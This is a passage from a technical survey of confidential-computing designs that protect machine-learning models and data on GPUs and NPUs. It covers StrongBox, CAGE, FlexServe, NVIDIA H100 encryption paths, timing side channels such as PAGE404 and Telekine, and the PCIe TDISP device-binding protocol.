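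Later accelerators have adopted the two halves of the idea separately. LPX has the fixed layout, but NVIDIA presents it as a way to increase speed and makes no security claims for it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms as supporting confidential computing and does not mention LPX. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, customers should assume that a host can read what LPX holds, including any activations that a protected GPU sends to it.

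*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for a Huawei NPU that also provides protection without a trusted CPU. The host still chooses where the model goes in the NPU's memory, but when it orders a run to start, the NPU's firmware removes the host's access to the model, the data and the working memory. The firmware then checks the queued operations against authentication codes from the data provider, which cover the address and order of each operation's program. It decrypts the protected contents only if the codes match. The layout is therefore fixed when the model loads rather than when the developer compiles it.

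Dhar and colleagues object that ITX requires extensive hardware changes and rules out interactive use, in which a programmer sends the accelerator one operation at a time. Their design changes the NPU's firmware, driver and runtime but not its hardware, and it works with PyTorch. On an Ascend 910A with 32 GB of memory, it slowed inference by 0.91% for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, both with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. Llama 2 13B ran out of memory on longer inputs.

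## Protecting accelerators that share memory with the host

Graviton and the H100 block the host from accessing their memory with a filter where the bus enters the device. An integrated GPU or NPU has no place for such a filter because it uses the same DRAM as the CPU. A model's weights lie among the operating system's pages, and the host can read them without going through the accelerator. It can map the weights' physical pages into a CPU page table and load from them, or have another device, such as a USB controller, copy them by DMA.

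Encrypting the DRAM is not enough, because the accelerator still needs plaintext to compute. Sang, Lee and colleagues note in *PORTAL* that encrypting device traffic on mobile chips also greatly reduces speed and increases power use. The designs below instead check accesses on their way to memory. These checks have to cover the CPU, the accelerator and every other device that can use DMA.

### Checks on the way to memory

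Arm chips, which dominate phones, offer several such checks, including a second stage of address translation. The operating system's page table translates a virtual address into an intermediate address, and a second table, which the operating system does not control, translates that into a physical address. If trusted software removes a page from the second table, the operating system cannot reach that page, no matter what it writes in its own table.

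TrustZone, Arm's older security system, divides a chip into a normal world for ordinary software and a secure world for sensitive code. Its address space controller sits between the DRAM and everything that uses it, and can give the CPU, the GPU and other devices different rights to the same memory. But it supports only eight memory regions, and each must be physically contiguous.

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds an ownership check for each physical page. After translation, the hardware looks the page up in a granule protection table, which records the world that the page belongs to. CCA runs confidential virtual machines, called realms, in a world of their own:

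| Software in | Can access pages marked |
|---|---|
| The normal world, including the host | Normal |
| The secure world | Normal or secure |
| The realm world | Normal or realm |
| The root world, which contains only the monitor | Any |

Only the monitor, which is firmware with the highest privilege on the chip, can change the granule protection table. The check against this table uses the physical address, so a forged page table entry does not bypass it. A hypervisor can map a realm's page, but the hypervisor's access to that page will fault.

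The IOMMU does the same job for devices. Arm's version, the system memory management unit (SMMU), can apply second-stage translation to a device's DMA and, on chips with CCA, the granule check.

### StrongBox: closing pages around each GPU task

StrongBox, which Wang, Deng and colleagues describe in *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, works on Arm chips that lack CCA. The attacker controls the kernel and the GPU driver. As in Graviton, the driver still allocates memory, builds the GPU's page tables and schedules work. A small runtime in TrustZone's monitor intervenes only when the GPU is about to handle protected data.

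StrongBox reserves a fixed part of DRAM for this data. In the prototype it had 256 MB for programs and buffers and 8 MB for GPU page tables. Second-stage translation controls the CPU's access to this memory page by page, while the address space controller handles the GPU and other devices. A protected task runs as follows:

1. The driver loads the program and the encrypted data, writes the GPU's page tables, waits until the GPU is idle and calls the monitor.
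2. The monitor removes the GPU's control registers from the second-stage table, so the operating system can no longer command the GPU. Only then does it check that no hidden task is running. In the opposite order, the host could start a task just after the check.
3. It closes the task's pages to the operating system and other devices, validates the page tables, decrypts the data, and verifies the data and the program.
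4. It starts the task and releases the CPU core for other work.
5. The GPU signals completion to the monitor instead of the driver. The monitor encrypts the results and returns the registers and pages.

A neural network runs as a long chain of tasks, each using the previous one's output. Encrypting that output and decrypting it again at every step would waste time, so StrongBox can leave it in plaintext between tasks. In the following example, the second task reads a buffer that the first one wrote:

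| Stage | GPU page tables | First task's input | Shared buffer | Second task's other buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Open | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| First task runs | Monitor checks each write | Plaintext, open to the GPU | Plaintext, open to the GPU | Ciphertext |
| Between tasks | Monitor checks each write | Ciphertext | Plaintext, closed to the operating system, GPU and other devices | Ciphertext |
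| Second task runs | Monitor checks each write | Ciphertext | Plaintext, open to the GPU | Plaintext, open to the GPU |
| Both finished | Open | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

Even the GPU cannot access the shared buffer between tasks, because the host could otherwise run a program on the GPU that reads the buffer.

### How StrongBox validates the page tables

The untrusted driver writes the GPU's page tables, so the monitor cannot trust them. Before the first protected task, it locks the memory that holds the tables and inspects every entry. It checks that no two entries lead to the same physical page, because an attacker could use such a pair to access the weights through its own buffer. It also checks that no entry leads outside the protected region, because the GPU could then write its results where the operating system can read them.

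After that, a fault occurs whenever the operating system tries to change an entry, and the monitor inspects the change before allowing it. The address space controller prevents other devices from writing to the tables by DMA. The host might still point the GPU at a different set of tables, so the monitor also checks the register that holds the tables' base address before each task.

Because the protection applies to whole pages, reopening one buffer would also expose any other buffer in the same page. Arm's closed-source OpenCL library, which programs use to run work on the GPU, sometimes put two buffers in one page. Wang and colleagues therefore allocated an extra page for each buffer and moved the buffer's start to the next page boundary.

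### What StrongBox costs, and where it fails

The prototype ran on a Juno R2, an Arm development board with a Mali-T624 GPU and 8 GB of memory. Six programs from the Rodinia suite took 4.70% to 15.26% longer than without protection. The longest-running program, which solves a system of linear equations, had the lowest overhead, going from 49.4 to 51.8 seconds. Ordinary CPU programs running at the same time slowed by 1.91% on average, compared with 1.28% when run alongside an unprotected GPU program.

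None of the six programs was a neural network. The protected region would also be far too small for a current language model, since 256 MB holds only about 134 million 16-bit weights, with no room left for activations. A larger region is possible, but while reserved it would leave less memory for everything else on the device.

StrongBox originally trusted all software in the secure world. Wang and colleagues later removed that assumption because the secure world's operating system had grown to about 340,000 lines of code. They used a second-stage table for the secure world, which Arm introduced in version 8.4 of its architecture. They could not buy a board that supported this feature, so they tested its functionality on Arm's simulator and used the equivalent feature in the normal world to estimate a slowdown of 0.14%.

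The design also depends on the machine having no hypervisor. A hypervisor normally writes the second-stage tables, so a hostile one could remap every page StrongBox removed. Most phones run without a hypervisor, but on a cloud server the hypervisor is part of the host.

### CAGE: checking ownership of physical pages

*CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) solves this with CCA's granule check, which no hypervisor can alter. CCA alone is not enough for a GPU, because it classes the GPU as a normal-world device. The GPU therefore cannot access a realm's memory, and the host can access anything the realm copies out for the GPU.

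The obvious remedy is to run the GPU driver inside the realm, as NVIDIA does with its CVMs. CAGE avoids this by giving the driver an imitation to manage, which the researchers call a stub task:

1. The user sends the GPU program and a description of its buffers to the host, and sends the data and a signature to the realm over an encrypted channel.
2. The driver builds the stub task as it would any other, with page tables and buffers of the right size. The buffers contain no secrets.
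3. When the stub's turn comes, the driver waits for the GPU to become idle and calls the monitor.
4. The monitor creates the real buffers inside the realm. It checks the driver's page table entries for duplicate or forbidden mappings, then copies the mappings into a new table in the realm, replacing the stub buffers with the real ones.
5. It closes the GPU's registers, the program's code and the task's control data to the host, and verifies the signature.
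6. It points the GPU at the new table, confirms that the GPU is idle and starts the task.
7. Afterwards, it flushes the GPU's caches and stored translations and returns control to the driver. The results stay in the realm.

CAGE then limits where the GPU can go. It keeps one set of granule protection tables for the CPU and other devices and a separate table for each realm's work on the GPU. While the GPU runs a task for realm 1, the two views of memory are:

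| Memory | Host and other devices | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Realm 1's data | Closed | Open |
| Realm 2's data | Closed | Closed |
| The task's code and control data | Closed | Open |
| The host's other memory | Open | Closed |

Graviton and StrongBox must catch a bad mapping when the driver makes it or before the GPU uses it. In CAGE, even if the GPU's page table contained an entry for another realm's weights, the access would fault because the granule table blocks access to that physical page. The entries must still be checked for mistakes within one realm, such as overlapping buffers.

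### CAGE's tests and the wait for hardware

No chip with CCA was available, so Wang and colleagues built two prototypes. The first ran on Arm's simulator, where a test device made memory accesses in place of a GPU, and showed that the checks block the accesses they should. The second, used to measure speed, ran on the same Juno board as for StrongBox and replaced CCA's new instructions with older ones that take a similar amount of time.

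On the board, the six Rodinia programs ran 0.58% to 5.31% slower under CAGE, and 2.45% slower on average. A path-finding program took about 3.1 seconds under CAGE, 3.0 without protection and 3.5 under StrongBox. CAGE is faster than StrongBox mainly because the realm decrypts the data before the GPU needs it, so nothing has to be encrypted or decrypted when a task starts or ends. Inference slowed by 1.24% for LeNet-5 and 7.64% for MobileNet-v1, two small image networks. For MobileNet-v1, preparing the real tasks took 74 milliseconds and changing the protection took less than 2.

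These figures include the time spent editing the tables but not the time spent looking pages up in them on every access, because the prototype's board had no granule check. The researchers acknowledge that both CAGE and the unprotected system may be slightly slower on real CCA chips. The networks were also tiny, with MobileNet using 37 MB.

CAGE also needs the GPU to have its own granule table. On several real chips, one SMMU serves multiple devices, and the specification that Wang and colleagues used requires all devices behind an SMMU to share one table. Opening a realm's pages to the GPU on such a chip would also open them to the other devices behind that SMMU. The researchers asked Arm to allow a separate table for each device.

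Nearly all research on CCA has been done without CCA hardware. *OpenCCA* (2025) lists eleven designs, including CAGE, whose developers used simulators and boards from older Arm generations. At the FOSDEM conference, Bertschi (2026) said that no CCA hardware was publicly available yet. He expected it first in data centres, in Microsoft's Cobalt 200 and probably NVIDIA's Vera in 2026, and in Fujitsu's Monaka in 2027.

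### FlexServe: a language model on a protected NPU

Language models are hard to run in TrustZone because they need so much memory. Llama 3.1 8B needs 7.5 GB for its weights even at 8 bits per weight. Reserving that much permanently would take nearly half the memory of a 16 GB phone. Reserving it on demand is slow, because the system must first move other data to free a contiguous block. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) measured 6.44 seconds to reserve 8 GB this way on a board whose memory was half full, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Phone makers also leave the NPU in the normal world, so the secure world has to run the model on the CPU, which took 30 seconds to process a 128-token prompt that the NPU processed in under 2.

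*TZ-LLM* (2025) keeps TrustZone's contiguous memory and hides part of the delay by fetching later layers while it computes earlier ones. It can do this because a model uses its weights in a known order.

FlexServe uses second-stage translation instead, which lets it protect scattered pages. The operating system still decides how much memory the model gets, but it cannot read that memory. When the model needs memory, a monitor requests free pages from the operating system, removes them from the operating system's second-stage table and from the SMMU tables of other devices, and assigns them to the inference program in the secure world.

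The monitor protects the NPU in a similar way. It hides the NPU's registers and the driver's code and data from the operating system, and runs the driver in a sandbox with its own second-stage table. While the NPU works for the secure world, its SMMU table contains only protected pages, so a bad command cannot make the NPU copy weights into ordinary memory. Switching the NPU between modes takes 0.21 milliseconds.

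When other apps need memory, the operating system can ask for pages back. The inference program gives up weights first, since it can reload them from storage, and the monitor returns the pages only after they have been overwritten with zeros. Key-value cache pages are encrypted and saved to storage before the program clears them. To save time, FlexServe promises the pages immediately and clears them in the background. If an app tries to access a page before it is cleared, the access waits until clearing finishes, so Graviton's fourth condition still holds.

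### FlexServe's results and gaps

Wu and colleagues tested FlexServe on a NanoPC-T6, a development board with 16 GB of memory and an NPU capable of 6 trillion operations per second. They ran Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After the first token, FlexServe produced tokens 0.57% to 6.29% more slowly than an unprotected version of the same system. It produced the first token 2.44 times as fast, on average, as a TrustZone version that also used the NPU but needed contiguous memory.

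Second-stage translation slowed ordinary CPU programs by 2.46%. FlexServe can switch it off when nobody has used the model for a while. Before protection goes off, a part of the monitor in TrustZone's secure memory records a hash of the rest. It checks the rest against that hash before switching protection on again, which takes about 3 milliseconds. The paper does not explain what happens to cached weights while the second stage is off. The operating system could read them then, so the monitor would have to clear them beforehand.

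The kernel can change the NPU driver's code while the NPU is in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues describe no check of that code when the monitor moves it into the sandbox. They assume only that the kernel was sound when the device started. The limits on the NPU would probably stop an altered driver from leaking the weights, but the driver might still make the NPU compute wrong results.

FlexServe protects the weights more fully than the prompts. If an ordinary app sends the prompt, a compromised kernel can read both the prompt and the returned answer in the app's memory. Only a program in the secure world can keep the prompt and answer secret. The design also puts its monitor where a hypervisor would go, so like StrongBox it suits a phone better than a rented server.

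### Server chips with a shared address space

NVIDIA's GH200, the Grace Hopper module that PAGE404 studied, lies between the two kinds of hardware. Its Hopper GPU has its own memory in the package but can also read the Grace CPU's memory over a fast link, NVLink-C2C. A program can allocate memory in the ordinary way and pass the same pointer to both processors. The GPU gets the physical addresses for that memory from the CPU's page tables.

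Protecting GPU memory is therefore not enough. Unless something else stops it, a host that controls the CPU's page tables can redirect the GPU's accesses to CPU memory without changing the GPU's own page tables. A granule check would block redirection into another owner's pages, but Bertschi's account implies that Grace does not have one.

The PAGE404 attack of October 2026 relies on page moves triggered by access counts. Hardware counters track the GPU's accesses to each 2 MB range of CPU memory. After 256 accesses, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU used last. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these shared counters.

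The attacker, an unprivileged tenant in its own container, runs a program that reads a page of CPU memory until the page is due to move, then counts how many more reads it can make before the move happens. On an idle machine the count is 20 to 30. It rises when the driver is busy with another tenant's requests, and how it changes over time depends on what that tenant is running.

| Target | Test | Result |
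|---|---|---|
| Which language model is running | 20 known models, none much above 3 billion parameters | Up to 94% correct |
| The same, on another cloud company's machine | Trained on one machine, tested on the other | 72% correct |
| Number of tokens processed | Gemma 3 1B, 20 prompts, one request at a time | Average error of 4.6 tokens |
| Which CPU program is running | 25 benchmarks from SPEC 2017 | Up to 89% correct |

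The attack estimates the combined length of the prompt and answer from the total running time. Prompts in the test were only 8 to 18 tokens long, while answers ran to 128 tokens. The attack therefore mostly measured answer length, and describing the result as "prompt length" overstates it. The attack would also be harder on a busy service that processes many requests at once, because the running time would no longer reflect a single user's request.

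These results came from delays in the shared driver. The counters provided a second channel, because one tenant can push out another's counter and so delay that tenant's page move. Two cooperating programs used this channel to send 8,500 bits per second between partitions, with a 1.5% error rate. The researchers also used it to identify ten GPU programs with about 94% accuracy, but only after changing those programs to keep their data in CPU memory.

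NVIDIA does not consider any of this a security issue, and the PAGE404 attacker never changed a page-table mapping or read the victim's memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues do not report testing the attack in confidential mode. If a GH200 were assigned entirely to one CVM, as in the H100 set-up that Gu and colleagues studied, unrelated tenants would not share the counters or the driver, so this particular attacker would have nothing to time.

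For machines that several customers share, the researchers propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver's work for each customer. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software already gives each customer a separate driver, but it does not support Arm processors such as Grace. Even on processors it does support, a manager on the host handles every driver's requests, so the delays might reappear there.

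## Protecting the commands and data that pass through host memory

The GPU's commands pass through host memory, so a host that cannot read device memory or change its mappings can still try to forge a command that copies the weights to an unprotected buffer.

On the H100, a forged command to copy data out of the Compute Protected Region (CPR) would yield only ciphertext, because the copy engines encrypt everything they move out of the region. But a forged command could still overwrite weights or start the wrong program on a user's data inside the region, so the GPU must also reject commands that did not come from the user's driver.

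### Tags and counters

NVIDIA protects traffic between the CVM and the GPU with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that encrypts each message and produces an authentication tag for it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the sender combines a 256-bit key with a 96-bit initialization vector that changes with every message, so the same prompt sent twice produces two different ciphertexts. If a vector repeated under the same key, an attacker who saw both ciphertexts could work out how the messages differ. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the tag it received.

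The vector also prevents replays, because the receiver takes it from its own counter and not from the message. If the host records message 42 and later delivers it in place of message 43, the copy engine checks it against vector 43, the tag does not match, and decryption fails. If the host drops message 43, the engine checks message 44 against vector 43, and decryption fails in the same way. The host can therefore stop the work by replaying or dropping messages, but it cannot change the result.

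Gu and colleagues found that all channels on one copy engine share the same keys, but each channel has its own two counters, one per direction. Presumably part of each initialization vector identifies the channel, since two channels that started counting from the same number would otherwise repeat vectors under the same key.

### Three kinds of engine and 44 keys

When NVIDIA's driver starts in the CVM, it opens a session with the GPU System Processor (GSP) using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides establish a master secret that the host cannot compute, then derive 44 session keys from it. The keys belong to three kinds of engine:

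| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Cryptography | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Handles the driver's management requests, small memory transfers and fault records | Encrypts and decrypts | 6 |
| SEC2, the security processor | Checks signed set-up commands and clears freed memory | Decrypts and verifies, but cannot encrypt | 6 |
| Eight logical copy engines | Move programs, weights, prompts and results | Encrypt and decrypt | 32 |

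Each copy engine has four keys because NVIDIA uses different keys for the two directions of transfer, and different keys for the kernel-mode drivers and CUDA's user-mode driver, which runs inside the user's program. The commands that write page tables use the kernel-mode keys, so an attacker who stole only a program's CUDA keys could not use them to forge those commands.

### One copy to the GPU

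Suppose a server program in the CVM sends a batch of prompts to an H100. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, confirmed that the CPU encrypts such data in software, using the OpenSSL library and the processor's AES instructions. Gu and colleagues intercepted OpenSSL's functions and saw which keys CUDA used. They inferred the remaining steps from NVIDIA's open-source drivers and patents:

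1. CUDA's user-mode driver encrypts the prompts in the CVM's private memory, using the copy engine's key for data going to the GPU.
2. It places the ciphertext and its tag in the bounce buffer.
3. It queues a copy command and notifies the GPU.
4. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext by DMA, checks the tag and decrypts the prompts into the CPR.
5. The copy engine writes an encrypted completion signal to shared memory.

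The compute engines cannot read the bounce buffer, because once they have used the CPR, they fault if they access memory outside it. Results therefore have to leave through a copy engine, and the driver decrypts them in the CVM.

The newer Blackwell GPUs still worked this way in August 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* traced the Linux kernel's own bounce buffer and found that only disk and network traffic used it, because NVIDIA's driver manages separate buffers for the GPU.

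### One launch

Starting a GPU program involves more kinds of data than a copy does. The code is large, so a copy engine loads it in advance, as it does the prompts. At launch, the CUDA driver prepares the program's arguments, which include the addresses of the weights and prompts. It also fills in a launch record with the number of threads, the registers and memory they need, and the locations of the code and arguments.

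On an unprotected GPU, the driver places a kernel's arguments and launch record in memory shared by the CPU and GPU. The command processor then reads the record to set up the compute engines. If the host could edit that record on an H100, it could point the launch at different code or data.

Gu and colleagues could not trace how the H100 prevents this, because CUDA's runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source. They saw the driver obtain one key for encrypting data sent to SEC2 and another for signing commands, and suggest this sequence:

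1. The driver encrypts the arguments and launch record and places them in shared memory.
2. SEC2 or another engine on the GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into the CPR.
3. The driver submits the launch command through a protected queue, perhaps one like the launch channels that handle page-table updates.
4. The command processor reads the launch record from the CPR and starts the compute engines.

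The keys are consistent with this account, but also with other designs. Any secure design would have to keep the command queue in the CPR or encrypt it in shared memory.

### Six paths through shared memory

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU and examined each for leaks. The table separates what they observed from what a host might be able to do with it:

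| Path | What it carries | Protection | Observed exposure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver calls to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths are readable | The host identifies calls, or reorders, repeats or skips them |
| Driver–GSP memory transfers | Reads and writes of 8 to 4,096 bytes in the CPR | Encrypted | The largest transfers take longer | The host infers transfer sizes from timing |
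| Fault records | Details of failed memory accesses | Encrypted | The buffer's position is readable in BAR0 | The host detects that a fault occurred |
| Unified memory | Page moves and page-table updates | Encrypted, but SEC2's set-up commands are only signed | SEC2's queue entries, position and completion signals are unprotected | The host redirects SEC2 to other commands |
| Memory clearing | Commands to erase freed pages | Signed | Commands are readable and completion signals are unprotected | The host makes unfinished clearing look complete |
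| CUDA | Programs, data, arguments and launches | Keys observed, but the mechanism is closed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Gu and colleagues confirmed the exposure in the first row. They used the hypervisor to dump the shared memory that carries the driver's calls, and found the headers in plaintext. A table in that memory lists the addresses of both queues and begins with its own address, so a host can easily recognize it. The headers show which message comes next and how many queue elements it occupies. The researchers write that a count above one reveals the type of call with high accuracy, but they give no figure. The host could infer from the type what the driver is doing, such as setting up a channel, but not the contents of the request.

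Gu and colleagues are less certain about tampering. The host can change the read and write positions, which might make the GSP or the driver process messages out of order, repeat one or skip one. They do not report trying this. If the GSP counts messages as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a repeated or misplaced call should fail its tag check, and the attack would only stop the GPU. The headers still need careful checking, because Lin and colleagues used a false element count from a compromised GPU to make the driver write outside a buffer.

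The timing result comes from the log of 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the call to the GSP took most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Gu and colleagues recorded these times in the driver, so they showed that size affects timing but not how accurately a host could measure the timing. They recommend making all calls take the same time or adding random delays. Neither would fully hide the size, since the host can probably see how much of the shared buffer changes.

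The paper's assessment of SEC2's unprotected queue position also changed. An earlier version treats redirecting SEC2 as denial of service. The later version says that the exposed fields compromise confidentiality and that tampering with them could partly undermine integrity. The signature on SEC2's commands would not by itself stop the host from resubmitting an old set, and the paper's description of this channel does not mention a counter.

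Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. In NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but Gu and colleagues found that SEC2's commands are only signed and its completion signals have no protection. They recommend encrypting the queue headers and positions too. Future systems that let the GPU access the CVM's private memory directly could move the queues there instead.

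None of the six results shows a host reading a weight, a prompt or an address from an encrypted message. However, the analysis does not cover the CUDA path, which carries nearly all of a model's data.

### What sizes and timing reveal

A host can still see that an encrypted message exists, and AES-GCM also reveals the message's length because the ciphertext is as long as the original data. If a server sends each token as an 8-byte number without padding, a 1,000-token prompt takes up 8,000 bytes in the bounce buffer, so the host could estimate the prompt's length from the size of the transfer. The host could also estimate an answer's length by counting the many small transfers that occur while it is generated. Serving many users in one batch would make both estimates less accurate.

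The host also helps deliver commands. Yang and colleagues explain that when a driver in an Intel CVM sends the GPU a command, such as a launch, the CPU switches to Intel's trusted TDX module, which passes the request to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can therefore record when each request arrives, even if it cannot read the command. The host can similarly detect completion signals. On the unified-memory path, the GPU encrypts the signal, but the host can still detect when the shared memory changes.

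Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Telekine*, tested what a host could learn from timing alone. They ran ResNet50, an image classifier, on an AMD GPU and recorded when each GPU program finished. Each layer of the network corresponds roughly to one program, and the running times vary slightly with the image. They then trained a second model to guess from these times what an encrypted image showed:

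| Possible kinds of image | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |
| 30 | A little over 6% | 3% |

The attacker can train the timing model on any images of the right kinds and does not need the victim's data. Processing images in batches did not prevent the attack. With four kinds of image and batches of 32, the timing model was right 65% of the time when every image in the batch was of the same kind, and 50% of the time when four fifths of them were.

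Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU takes a different amount of time to multiply by zero, so each layer's timing depends on how many zeros the image produces there. When they set all the model's weights to zero, the attack's accuracy fell almost to chance. The network's total running time revealed very little, so the attack depends on timing each layer separately.

In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs, and Hunt and colleagues took their timings from a function in the GPU's runtime library, which was easier than collecting them in the operating system. The experiment therefore does not show that a host could classify images on an H100. However, confidential mode does little to disguise the timing. Yang and colleagues measured an H100 in its developer mode and found that GPU programs ran at almost the same speed with protection on, unless they used unified memory.

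### Telekine: fixed sizes at fixed times

Hunt and colleagues designed Telekine so that the traffic looks the same whatever the data contains. It moves the user's application and the GPU's runtime library from the cloud to the user's machine. An untrusted relay on the cloud server passes encrypted messages to a GPU that has protection like Graviton's.

Telekine reduces all of the application's GPU requests to copies and launches. It splits or pads each copy to a standard size, pads each launch command to 320 bytes, and sends both on a fixed schedule. In the neural network tests, it sent 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If the application had nothing to send, Telekine sent dummy copies and launches.

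A fixed schedule still leaks timing if copies have to wait for computation. On an ordinary GPU, the copy that returns a result waits for the program that produces it, so the copy's start time reveals when the program finished. Telekine puts copies and launches in separate queues and fetches a result buffer in every scheduled slot, whether or not the result is ready. When the computation finishes, the GPU adds a marker to the buffer. The user's machine decrypts each copy and checks for the marker. If the marker is missing, the machine tries again in the next slot. The host sees an encrypted copy of the same size each time.

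Telekine needs a GPU that takes commands from its queue at a steady rate even while a long program is running, accepts launches that do nothing, and doesn't send the CPU an interrupt when a program finishes. The GPU must also turn off performance counters and unified memory, and run only one customer's programs at a time. The H100 turns off its performance counters in confidential mode, but neither NVIDIA's white paper nor Gu and colleagues' analysis describes a way to take commands at a steady rate or hide when programs finish.

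The host can still see how long the whole job takes unless the user disguises it. It can also recognize the type of work if different applications use different schedules, as Telekine's neural networks and graph algorithms did. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that computation might also slow the copies slightly, although they saw no sign of this in their tests.

### What a fixed schedule costs

The prototype used AMD Radeon RX Vega 64 cards, which have no protected mode, so the relay decrypted launch commands to simulate the time a protected GPU would spend on them. On a simulated network with a 10-millisecond round trip, training took 19% longer for ResNet, 10% longer for InceptionV3 and 22% longer for DenseNet than on a local, unprotected GPU. The fixed schedule accounted for 4, 3 and 6 percentage points of these slowdowns. Most of the rest came from controlling the GPU over a network.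 With a 50-millisecond round trip, DenseNet training took more than twice as long as on the local GPU.

Inference on small batches was much slower. These are the times for ResNet on the simulated network, compared with an unprotected cloud server that also received its images over the network:

| Images per batch | Unprotected | Telekine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 273 ms |
| 8 | 42 ms | 270 ms |
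| 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms |
| 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms |

Telekine took about as long to process one image as eight, which suggests that most of the delay came from network round trips and waiting for scheduled slots. Over a real connection between Austin and Dallas, a batch of 64 images took 481 milliseconds with Telekine and 462 without protection, but a single image still took ten times as long with Telekine.

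The delay for small batches would be a serious problem for a chatbot. A language model generates each token from the previous ones, so if every token had to return to the user's machine before the next could begin, a 30-millisecond schedule would allow at most 33 tokens per second. Keeping the generation loop on the GPU or using shorter slots with smaller copies would help.

Running the application in a CVM next to the GPU would remove the network delay, but Hunt and colleagues decided against protected CPU environments because Intel and Arm exclude side channels from their guarantees. *OTRO* (2026) describes one such side channel in the tokenizer, which runs in the CVM and splits a prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in large tables. A hostile host can use page faults and shared caches to observe which parts of the tables the tokenizer reads, even though all traffic to the GPU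 is encrypted.

*OTRO* uses oblivious RAM to hide which table entries a program needs. Oblivious RAM does not hide the prompt's length in bytes, so *OTRO* also sorts requests into length ranges, which makes the length harder to measure precisely.

Researchers know less about leaks from the model itself. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, reports that nobody has systematically studied what a model's attention patterns or key-value cache use reveal when it runs in a TEE. The same is true of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a larger one to check. The number of drafted tokens the larger model accepts depends on the text and could affect the timing that a host sees.

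## Binding the device to one confidential VM

On the H100, every message between the CVM and the GPU crosses memory that the host can rewrite, and only encryption protects the message. The alternative is to let the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. The data then needs no staging area, but its safety depends on two mappings outside the GPU, both of which the hypervisor controls on an ordinary server.

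The first mapping leads from the virtual machine to the device. When a driver writes to a GPU register, the hypervisor's page tables translate the virtual machine's address into a physical one. The BARs and the routing registers in the PCIe root complex then determine which device receives the write. The second mapping leads from the device to memory. The GPU sends a DMA request containing one of the virtual machine's addresses, which the IOMMU translates using tables the hypervisor wrote.

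### What the hypervisor could change

According to AMD's white paper on its SEV-TIO design (2023), a hypervisor could misuse the first mapping by putting the GPU's register ranges in the wrong order, leaving gaps between them, or connecting them to a different device. The CVM cannot rule this out by reading the BARs, because the hypervisor emulates the configuration space that contains them.

With the second mapping, the hypervisor could send the GPU's output to a page it can read, or have the GPU fetch data that the hypervisor prepared. It could also set everything up correctly, wait until the CVM has finished checking, and then move a BAR.

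HIX, the 2019 enclave design, relied on modified CPUs to prevent such changes. The PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCI Express, has since published a protocol that provides similar protection for any device that supports it.

### TDISP, step by step

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from 2022, assigns devices to CVMs in units called interfaces. An interface can be a whole GPU or a virtual function, which is one of several parts of a device that each behave like a separate device. A CVM can have several interfaces, but each interface belongs to only one CVM at a time.

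The protocol runs between two trusted security managers, one on the device and one on the host. Intel uses its TDX module as the host's security manager, and AMD uses firmware on its Secure Processor, a separate processor within the CPU chip. The hypervisor starts each step and carries the messages, because it controls the device's mailbox. Once the two managers have agreed on keys, they encrypt their messages so that the hypervisor can't read them.

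Intel (2025) sets out the sequence in its architecture specification for TDX Connect, the company's implementation:

1. **Identify the device.** The TDX module obtains the device's certificate chain, which shows who made it.
2. **Set up a secure session.** The module and the device agree on keys using SPDM, and the device sends signed measurements of its firmware and settings. The module then generates separate keys for encrypting the PCIe link and installs them at both ends.
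3. **Lock the configuration.** The hypervisor configures the interface and asks the module to lock it. From then on, the device treats any change that affects security as an error.
4. **Report the configuration.** The device lists the interface's register ranges and their attributes. The hypervisor passes this report to the CVM with the certificates and measurements. The CVM hashes them, and the module compares the results with hashes that it stored earlier.
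5. **Accept the mappings.** The hypervisor requests the register and DMA mappings, which the module marks as pending. They do not work until the CVM accepts them.
6. **Run.** The CVM asks to start the interface, and the module sends the device an encrypted start message.

The first two steps happen once per device and the others once per interface. An ordinary Linux driver could also install the link keys in step 2. *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a request to add this code to Linux, explains that trusted firmware installs them so that it can later certify the device at a CVM's request. The reliability of the CVM's decision depends on how hard those records are to forge or borrow.

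In the 2023 white paper, an interface starts running only after the CVM has decided to trust it. AMD's current firmware, described in the *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025), uses a single command to lock the interface and set it running before the CVM has checked anything. The CPU still blocks the device from accessing private memory, and the CVM from accessing the device's registers, until the CVM approves each kind of access. On AMD systems, an interface in the run state may therefore not have passed the CVM's checks.

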